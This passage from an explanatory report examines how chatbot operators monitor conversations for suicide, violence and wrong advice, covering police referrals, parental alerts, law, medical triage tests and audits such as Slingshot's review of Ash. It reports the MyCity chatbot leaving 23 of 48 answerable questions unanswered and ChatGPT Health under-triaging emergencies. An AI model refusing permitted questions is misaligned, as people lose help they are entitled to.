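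A second test addresses that objection. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published it on 23 November 2026 as *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa describes the method in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Researchers created four accounts for 13-year-olds in the US, Canada, the UK and Ireland, linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day. They then asked the same 30 questions from each account, a third of them about suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation each time.

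The British and Irish parents received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. Neither a slow start after linking nor an ordinary queue can explain the missing alerts.

If trained reviewers read the cases first, as OpenAI says they do, the two successful alerts show that the whole process, including their review, can take less than 15 minutes. The accounts seem to have been new, so the Institute's theory about account history cannot be the full explanation either.

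Four accounts are too few to conclude that alerts work in Europe and fail in North America. If two of the four had failed at random, both failures would have been on the same side of the Atlantic one time in three. The chatbot's answers may also have differed between accounts, although the questions were the same. The test does show that the alerts are inconsistent, because four teenagers asked the same questions and only two parents were alerted.

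Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses* (2026) reports the group's own, harsher claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is true if each conversation is counted separately, since the whole test produced only three alerts. But a parent who has just learned that a child may be suicidal gains little from another alert about the next question, so for suicide and self-harm it is fairer to count parents, half of whom received an alert. None of the four parents received one about eating disorders, although the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful.

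### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European programme on children's online safety, reports that OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account over possible violence and that the company had banned it, but that nobody escalated the report to law enforcement. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, says the account was flagged months before the attack.

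OpenAI said afterwards that the conversations had not met its threshold for a referral, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. The detector and the reviewers had therefore done much of what the company wanted, and any failure was in the rule for telling the police.

The word "imminent" is the obvious weakness, because someone who describes an attack months in advance may be a credible threat without being about to act. OpenAI's April 2026 criteria partly address this, since a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing for the company to see a risk. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it would refer the same account under its revised approach. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

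A ban may stop someone from using one account to plan an attack, but the person can still carry it out. The ban can also remove the operator's only way to see what the person is thinking, as would have happened if the attacker had moved to another company's chatbot.

A referral from OpenAI might not have prevented the attack. The Canadian police said afterwards that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have changed how police assessed the danger, or officers might have visited once more and left. Still, the history shows why a company should not judge a threat only by the information it can see. A reviewer might reasonably think that only one such user in 1,000 will attack anyone. If information in police records multiplies the odds of an attack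 by 50, the probability rises to about 5%, which would deserve serious attention.

### The arrests in Florida and Brazil

In the Florida case, a woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. The woman was arrested and now faces a charge of making a written threat, a serious felony in Florida, according to Wilkins, who draws on the local broadcaster WINK News.

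The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary". She could have been recording a real plan, or venting because she thought nobody would read it. The charge does not settle whether she intended to attack anyone. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so the case may raise the odd question of whether a private chat becomes a criminal threat because the company's staff can read it.

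Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo and accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo, citing press reports, writes that OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son.

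If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child. The man's lawyer denies the accusation and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that he was continuing a violent story the chatbot had suggested, or that he kept planning after it repeatedly told him to stop. An operator that trains its reviewers to read flagged messages in context should give the police the same context, at least where the law permits.

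The Brazilian route also had more steps than the one in Florida. A report that passes from a company to the FBI, then to a foreign ministry and a local police force, can be delayed at each stage. A company's one-hour target would make little difference if the next office took a week.

### OpenAI's 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the announcement leaves out which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, and how the total compares with earlier quarters. It also omits the number of users or conversations the referrals came from.

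As evidence for its claim, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. If the authorities held the farmer for 54 days until 13 August, they detained him around 20 June. OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began, so his case cannot be one of the 200.

Arrests are also an imperfect measure of success, because police may arrest someone who was never dangerous or prevent an attack by visiting someone without arresting them. A more useful report would include how many referrals the police investigated, how many led them to weapons or other evidence of a plan, and how many they concluded involved no threat. Even those figures would not show how many dangerous users OpenAI never reported.

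Besides receiving referrals, authorities also request data from OpenAI. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data and 146 requests for the content of conversations from January to June 2026. The referral figures cover a different period, but OpenAI seems to volunteer information about possible violence far more often than governments ask for it in an emergency.

OpenAI has said its planned six-monthly safety reports will include data on how well its safeguards work, but it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the results of those referrals.

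### Should companies report earlier?

The argument for earlier reporting is that a chatbot company may be the only one to see a plan while there is still time to stop it. The company can compare conversations over months, but it cannot visit a home or check whether someone owns a gun. A report lets the police combine the company's information with their own. If the purpose of the report is to find out whether the danger is real, it makes little sense for the company to wait until it is certain.

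The first argument against reporting users is that attacks are so rare that even an accurate process would report mostly harmless people. Suppose that 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and that a company's process catches all of them while wrongly reporting just one harmless user in 100,000. It would report about 10,000 harmless people, and only 1% of its referrals would be right. OpenAI reports far fewer people than that. It has more than a billion weekly users and made 200 referrals in a quarter, or fewer than one for every five million users. This limits how many innocent users it can have reported, but doesn't show how many attackers it missed.

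After a mistaken report, an innocent person may be searched, arrested or held in custody for weeks before anyone reads the full conversation. People who write violent fiction or have intrusive thoughts about harming others are at particular risk, because their messages can resemble a plan to hurt someone.

Police visits can also be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. In the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the US, about a fifth of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. Most visits end without a shooting, so this figure does not measure the risk of an individual visit. It is still a good reason to send a crisis team instead of armed officers when the main danger is suicide.

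Reporting may also discourage people from seeking help. Someone who treats a chatbot as a diary is likely to be less candid after reading about the Florida arrest, or may switch to an unmonitored model that runs on their own computer. If so, the operator loses the chance to talk that person out of violence or direct them to care. The size of this effect is unknown. A fall in violent messages after a well-known arrest could mean that fewer people were planning violence or that more were hiding their plans.

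How much evidence a company needs before reporting a user to police depends mainly on how police respond. A company can report at a fairly low probability of violence if police usually have a quiet conversation with the person and check their records, but it needs much stronger evidence if they usually make an arrest. The Tumbler Ridge case supports dropping a strict requirement that an attack be imminent, but it gives much less support for reporting threats that a trained reviewer finds implausible.

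### What the law requires

California and New York require some chatbot operators to have a plan for suicidal users, but neither state's law makes them tell a relative or the police. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion" chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not ordinary customer-service bots. An operator must maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish details of the protocol on its website.

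From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. These reports will be useful, but the number of crisis referrals, like OpenAI's count of police referrals, will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in danger or that the threshold for referral is low. The law also allows people harmed by a violation to sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

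New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also regularly remind users that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law covers only systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. This definition is narrower than California's, so a general chatbot could more easily fall outside it.

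Illinois instead limits AI therapy. Under a 2025 law, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. They can still use it for administrative work and some other support. The law also bars them from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, this ban might cover a classifier that checks conversations with a clinic's chatbot for suicidal intent, though a court could well treat a safety check differently. A related Nevada law prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

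Duties to report to the authorities are narrower. US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual exploitation to a national clearinghouse, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. For threats of violence, federal law allows but does not require a provider to disclose a user's communications in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this applies to private exchanges with a chatbot, because the rule was written for services that store content on behalf of users.

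Canada first responded to the Tumbler Ridge attack by putting pressure on OpenAI. The government called the company's representatives to Ottawa within two weeks, and OpenAI promised to change its referral criteria and set up a direct contact with the national police. This was much faster than passing a law, but a company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes. A legal duty to report would be more durable, but it would also encourage companies to refer doubtful cases to protect themselves.

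## Checking health advice and official information

A detector that looks for danger in users' messages will not flag a wrong answer about tax or a baby's fever. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people in the UK on low incomes with tax. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot said no, but UK tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

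### Comparing an answer with its sources

GOV.UK Chat and MATRI, the WhatsApp assistant for maternal health in India, both use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of approved text for passages close in meaning to the question, passes the best ones to a language model and tells it to answer only from them. A source check then tests whether the passages support the claims in the answer.

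An LLM judge can make this comparison, but it needs to see the retrieved passages. When MATRI's developers first let a judge rely on its own knowledge, it agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It gave lower scores to answers that admitted not knowing, gave higher scores to fluent but unsupported claims, and treated guidelines specific to India as mistakes. Agreement improved substantially once the developers gave it the passages and told it to assess only whether the passages supported the claims.

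A bad answer can still pass a source check if the search missed an important passage. The developers wrote 100 test questions that each needed evidence from several passages, 6.5 on average. Their chosen search method found at least one useful passage in its top ten results for 88% of the questions, but on average those ten results included only 43% of the useful passages. An answer can therefore agree with everything the model received and still omit the symptom that should send a woman to hospital. For this reason, the Government Digital Service scores GOV.UK Chat's answers separately for faithfulness to the retrieved text, factual accuracy and completeness.

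The user may also have left out something important. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment, and the answer began with a firm no. The charge applies when total income exceeds £35,000, so that answer is right only if the person has little other income. The chatbot then suggested checking this, but someone in a hurry might read only the first line.

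Missing information matters in medicine too. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom assistant. Four versions pressed users for more information, and one let users lead the conversation. Among participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions included that diagnosis in their top five suggestions about 72% to 78% of the time, and each did significantly better than the user-led version. A check on the final answer would not reveal that the chatbot had failed to ask a necessary question.

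An error from an outdated source is harder to detect because the answer matches the source. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) reports an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI summary put the cost of setting up a charity at £40 by post or £13 online, but the fee for incorporating a company had been £124 by post or £100 online since February 2026. The postal fee was £40 until 2024, so the summary may have come from an old page. If so, checking the summary against that page would not have revealed the error. GOV.UK Chat's search favours up-to-date pages, which helps, but a recently edited page can still contain an old figure.

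Approved sources can also disagree. MATRI tells a woman who reports reduced fetal movement to seek care the same day, while Noora Health's rules treat it as an emergency in the second and third trimesters. Both assistants could follow their own rules and still give different advice, so clinicians have to decide which rule is right.

### Declining to answer

When there is little guidance on a subject, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer or none. In an early pilot, it sometimes failed to answer because it could not interpret the user's question, so the Government Digital Service made it ask clarifying questions. The chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

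Declining works only if the software can detect that it lacks the answer. GOV.UK Chat gave a confident answer about the gift of the house, so telling it to decline when unsure would probably not have helped.

Operators should count unnecessary refusals as well as wrong answers. New York City's MyCity chatbot answered questions about business rules and, later, other city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the city's own analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer. The chatbot did not answer 23 of them, including five about childcare. Parents who get no answer may turn to a search summary that nobody has checked.

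### Detecting a missed emergency

MATRI checks for emergencies twice. Before writing an answer, it uses rules to detect phrases such as "heavy bleeding" and an embedding model to compare the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies. The language model must then begin its output with an urgency label, so it can still escalate a case that the first check missed. The developers tested the whole system on 150 patient profiles, each turned into a query in English, Hindi and Assamese.

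| What the patient needed | Told to seek care | Not told to seek care |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate care | 131 | 4 |
| Care the same day | 108 | 27 |
| Neither | 24 | 156 |

The second check produced 160 of the 263 escalations, and the first produced the other 103. On its own, the first check would have caught at most 38% of the 270 cases that needed care. Fourteen of the 131 immediate emergencies received the less urgent, same-day advice, which could be a dangerous delay.

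Some of the rules have predictable gaps. The software ignores a danger phrase if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it, so that it doesn't react to "no heavy bleeding". But it could also ignore the danger phrase in "I do not know what to do, heavy bleeding since morning", and the other checks would have to catch that message.

General chatbots have trouble with emergencies too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published the first independent safety evaluation of it the next month, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, the researchers gave the chatbot 16 variations of each, and three physicians judged how urgent each case was. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health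 recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies and more urgent care than needed in 65% of non-urgent cases.

epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but underestimated the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the early stages of respiratory failure. When a case description played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high. This is a serious weakness because people often play down their own symptoms. If an operator uses a similar model to check the chatbot's advice, the checker may miss the same cases.

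The product's crisis banner was also unreliable. It appeared consistently when a fictional patient made vague, passive statements about suicide (heise online, *ChatGPT Health*), but sometimes failed to appear in higher-risk cases (Digital Health, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, 2026). Operators should measure the banner's sensitivity separately for each level of risk, because measuring only how often it appears could miss this problem.

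The 52% figure is less precise than readers might expect from 960 responses, because those responses came from only 60 cases, and not all of them were emergencies. The test also covered the product as it was in early 2026 and used written cases instead of real patients.

### Approval before release: guardrailed AMIE

A service can have a physician approve medical advice before sending it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. Nearly all of the researchers work for Google.

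The assistant first asks about the patient's symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it. It does not tell the patient what it suspects or what to do. A second program checks each reply for individual medical advice and can revise it up to three times. After the conversation, the assistant writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads these alongside the transcript, edits them and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

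In the trial, actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
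|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE clearly did best at preparing a case under these rules. But the clinicians had no training in consulting by text while withholding advice, and physicians don't normally work that way. The trial therefore does not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary practice.

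The physicians' review was less successful. The reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the raters approved of the reviewers' decisions in only half of the cases, mostly because they thought the notes needed different edits. The edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the raters and reviewers may have had different ideas of what a good note is. The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented. Still, a physician's approval does not guarantee that an answer is right, particularly given automation bias.

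Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so the same physicians could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. That would be valuable in a clinic but far too little for a service with millions of users. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long, and some wanted to ask the patient questions directly.

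This arrangement also makes patients wait. The health company Alan shortens the delay with its chatbot Mo. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes, so Alan needs doctors on duty whenever Mo is available. The doctor can also edit the reply or take over the conversation.

### Weekly review at MATRI

MATRI answers immediately, and people review its conversations each week. The reviewers first remove greetings, duplicates and other messages without content. They then look for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations, calculation errors, failures to use what the user said earlier, poor search results and slow replies. They record recurring patterns and recommend changes.

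Reviewers can catch errors that a source check would miss. For example, if the chatbot miscalculates how many weeks pregnant a woman is, its advice may match the guidelines for the wrong stage of pregnancy. But if reviewers check conversations only once a week, they may find a missed emergency up to seven days late.

The developers do not use the reviews to estimate an error rate, and clinicians do not confirm the reviewers' risk labels. The published test results may not apply to the live service, because the tests used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to write answers and the service started in January 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real messages also seem to differ from the test queries. In the test, MATRI wrongly escalated 13% of the queries that needed no urgent care, but when the developers ran 781 real questions through the system, only 17 (about 2%) triggered a fixed safety reply of any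 kind.

The service is still a pilot. The 14,961 users assigned to MATRI sent 57% more substantive messages per person in their first two weeks than users of the older system, which matched questions to prepared answers. This suggests that people found MATRI worth using, but message counts don't measure whether its advice was correct or improved their health.

### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service uses subject experts and automated tools to check GOV.UK Chat. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK, so one that covers only part of a question may fail. By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. In live conversations, software flags possible safety or quality problems for people to review.

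Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot received more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release in March, and performed at the same level as in the latest pilot. If all the questions were within scope and the chatbot answered 88% of them, about 1,300 answers fell short of the standard. Many of these were probably incomplete rather than false.

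A chatbot can have high overall accuracy but do poorly on one subject. For example, if a fifth of questions are about tax, and the chatbot gets 70% of those and 95% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is 90%. LITRG's test suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, although its sample was small. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so the Government Digital Service should publish accuracy by subject.

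Government departments can correct the guidance, and the Government Digital Service can improve how the chatbot finds and uses it. But the team does not fix individual questions separately, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. This approach is sensible, but a known wrong answer could remain for weeks while engineers look for a general solution. In the meantime, the team could have the chatbot decline questions on that subject and link to the official page.

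The checks also slow the service. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers. Showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest tested well, but the team would have to redesign some of its safety checks to do this.

GOV.UK Chat officially launched in May 2026. It was available only in the GOV.UK app, with website tests planned for later that year. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental.

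### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow the rules. Journalists soon found that it described some illegal practices as legal. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and shops could refuse cash. The city improved some answers, added disclaimers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would accept.

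The city struggled to show that these changes had worked. At a council hearing, an official from the city's technology office said the office had reduced errors but could not say by how much (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). The office later told auditors that accuracy was above 95%.

The auditors found that the office had reached this figure by counting only some of the questions people asked. When the auditors divided by all the questions, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out answers that its own staff classed as having "room for improvement".

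The office and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The office divided the negative ratings by all the questions and reported about 2% negative feedback. The auditors divided them by the number of ratings and reported 71%. The office's method counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, but the auditors' figure may be too high because unhappy people are more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures accuracy, since someone who gets a pleasant but wrong answer may give it a thumbs up.

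The auditors also asked the same question about disposing of business waste twice. The chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording, such as "nyc" for "NYC", also affected its answers. The office's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, although repeating a sample of questions each week would have been an easy way to find them.

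The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, after Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable". A 2025 law requires New York to create an office to assess the city's algorithms and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June, but there was no sign of it in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### Questions about voting

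A wrong answer about voting may be impossible to put right, because someone who misses a registration deadline or brings the wrong document may lose their vote. For the 2024 US election, OpenAI had ChatGPT refer people to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, when they asked how or where to vote, and Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections. Both safeguards prevent most factual mistakes, but only when the software recognises that a question is about voting.

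Outside groups can check the answers that chatbots give. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, including one on voter ID, every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for accuracy, openness about uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance. No chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere.

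Voters need photo ID at polling stations for UK general elections, but not for Scottish Parliament elections. A chatbot answer that cites a genuine official page about general elections could therefore mislead someone voting in a Scottish Parliament election. Repeating a test daily can also reveal changes that a single test would miss, although Full Fact cannot correct the chatbots.

### Correcting a rule and telling past users

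If a benefits page shows an old income limit for a month and 2,000 people ask a chatbot about it, every answer will match the page but be wrong. The operator should correct the page, update the copy that the chatbot searches, and ask the same questions again to check that the answers have changed. Reviewing the 2,000 conversations one at a time would be a poor use of staff time.

This protects the next person who asks, but the first 2,000 may still believe they are not entitled to the benefit, so the operator also needs to find and contact them. GOV.UK Chat cites the pages it uses, so the Government Digital Service could search its records for answers based on the faulty page. Users sign in with an account linked to an email address, but whether the service can connect an old answer to that address depends on what it stores.

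None of the accounts of GOV.UK Chat, MyCity or MATRI describes telling past users that an answer was wrong. When New York closed the MyCity chatbot, the city posted a notice that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to its main website. An employer who had followed the chatbot's advice and taken workers' tips would not have learned from this notice that the advice was wrong.

When ASHABot, an assistant for community health workers in India, cannot answer a question, nurse-midwives vote on an answer, and the knowledge base improves over time, according to Vedadi and colleagues. This process does not address questions the chatbot has already answered wrongly.

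General chatbots can also keep repeating an error after its source has been corrected. In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims after the charity had published articles about them.

For now, users have to protect themselves. LITRG reminds taxpayers that they are responsible for following the rules and advises people to take screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers. Screenshots matter because users who clear their chats lose access to their earlier questions and answers (*About GOV.UK Chat*, 2025).

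If an operator contacted everyone about every small mistake, people would soon learn to ignore the messages. The operator could send them only for errors that might harm someone's health or cause them to lose money or a legal right, especially when there is still time to act.

### What medical device law requires

Makers of medical devices already have duties of this kind. In the EU and Great Britain, a manufacturer that corrects a safety problem in a device on the market must send users a safety notice. In the US, manufacturers normally notify customers when they recall or correct a device that poses a health risk. The law in all three places also requires some monitoring after release.

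| | Monitoring duty | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Record and assess complaints; the Food and Drug Administration can order further surveillance of some devices | Usually 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Great Britain, since June 2025 | Actively collect and review safety data under a written plan | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat |
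| European Union | Actively collect and review safety data under a written plan | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat |

Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

These duties apply only if the maker intends the software for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. An assistant like g-AMIE, which proposes a diagnosis and treatment for a particular patient, would almost certainly be covered if a company sold it for clinical use. General chatbots usually fall outside the law because their makers do not offer them as medical products. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although it tells people how urgently they need care. A disclaimer does not always exempt a product, since regulators can also consider how the company advertises it and what it does.

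Device law also doesn't usually cover general wellbeing apps or government chatbots that answer questions about tax or business rules. MATRI operates in India, so none of these three sets of rules covers it.

Even for a medical device, the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the maker learns of it. Someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and becomes seriously ill may never link the illness to the advice, in which case a complaints system will not record the error. The British and European duty to look actively for problems is therefore better suited to catching wrong answers than a system that relies mainly on complaints.

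## Finding the cases that monitoring missed

An operator that reviews only flagged conversations can work out how many of its flags were right, but not how many people at risk it missed. Suppose two services each flag 100 conversations a day, and reviewers at each confirm 55 of them. Their review records would look the same even if 60 people were at risk at the first service and 550 at the second. In that case, the first service's software would have caught 92% of the people at risk, and the second's only 10%.

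To count missed cases, someone has to read conversations that the software did not flag. In a random audit, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of missed cases in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole service. Complaints and news reports also reveal missed cases, but mostly cases where somebody noticed the harm.

Missed cases are hard to find because they are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a risk that the software missed, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 to find one. An operator can narrow the search by running a second, different detector over the conversations, as Slingshot AI did in its audit of Ash.

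### The Ash audit

Slingshot drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge assessed each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's live classifier had not. They agreed on 97% of them, and a third psychologist settled the others.

| | September | December |
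|---|---|---|
| Positive judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, the live classifier had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| The chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of these 80 confirmed cases. The other three involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" just as the conversation ended. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number until two conversations later. In the third, a user wanted to self-harm, and the chatbot calmed them but didn't mention any resources. The user had received resources a week earlier and received them again three days after this conversation.

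Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold for December to reduce the psychologists' workload. The psychologists read about six conversations per confirmed case in September and only two in December. The higher threshold would still have found all three failures, since the judge had flagged each at least three times. It may have left out other cases that the classifier missed and the chatbot handled, so the December total of 35 is not comparable with September's 45.

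The totals also depend on what the judge counts as a risk. Its instructions give "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" as an example of distress that does not justify a flag without other signs. "I'm just tired of being here" might not count by itself either. The instructions also state that the live system did not flag the conversation, although it had flagged 456 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. This statement may make the judge less likely to flag borderline cases.

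### Three failures out of how many?

The same three failures can produce very different rates.

| Fraction | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 80 | 3.75% | How often the chatbot also failed when the classifier had missed a confirmed risk |
| 3 of 800 | 0.38% | How often a conversation flagged by the judge was a confirmed failure |
| 3 of 20,000 | 0.015% | How often any conversation in the audit was a confirmed failure |

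The paper's abstract gives the middle figure, which is the hardest to interpret. Its denominator is the 800 flagged conversations, which include at least 264 false alarms, so a less accurate judge would make Ash look safer. Another 800 false alarms would have halved the rate without any change in how Ash treated its users. The 800 conversations were also flagged using two different thresholds. Applying the threshold of at least three positive runs to both months gives 3 of 482, or 0.62%.

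The rate of 3 in 20,000 is low mainly because few conversations contain a risk, so the rate of 3 in 80 is more useful for judging the chatbot as a second defence. With so few failures, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

Stamatis and colleagues say their primary measure is the share of confirmed at-risk conversations in which neither defence provided resources. They cannot calculate it exactly because clinicians did not routinely check the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged. If all 456 were truly at-risk, the rate would be 3 of 536, or 0.6%. If none were, it would be 3 of 80, or 3.75%.

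These figures all leave out any case that the judge also missed. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, made this point about the first version of the audit. He found the results reassuring but called them a lower bound.

### The random sample of 600

The revised paper addresses this objection by adding a blinded random sample of 600 conversations, which does not depend on the judge. The chatbot had given crisis resources to all six people clinicians found to be at risk. Stamatis and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that the whole system fails in at most 0.5% of conversations.

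However, only 1% of the sampled conversations contained a risk. Failures in 0.5% of all conversations could therefore mean failures in half of the conversations where someone was at risk. Six successes alone cannot rule out a high failure rate, because a system that failed 39% of people at risk would still help six in a row about 5% of the time.

The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many risks the live classifier misses. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations contained a risk, there were about 200, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on six cases. The true total could be above 400, in which case the 80 known misses would be less than 20% of it. Still, the estimate suggests that Ash relies heavily on the chatbot's own ability to recognise danger.

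Four of the authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from the company. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the labels. Every conversation came from a user who had agreed to share data for research, and people who hide suicidal thoughts from others may be less willing to agree. The audit also excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, so it would have left out someone who wrote one alarming message, read the reply and never came back.

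### The rule of three

The 0.5% limit comes from a shortcut called the rule of three, which works as follows. Suppose a system fails in a share p of at-risk conversations, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that n such conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

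Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

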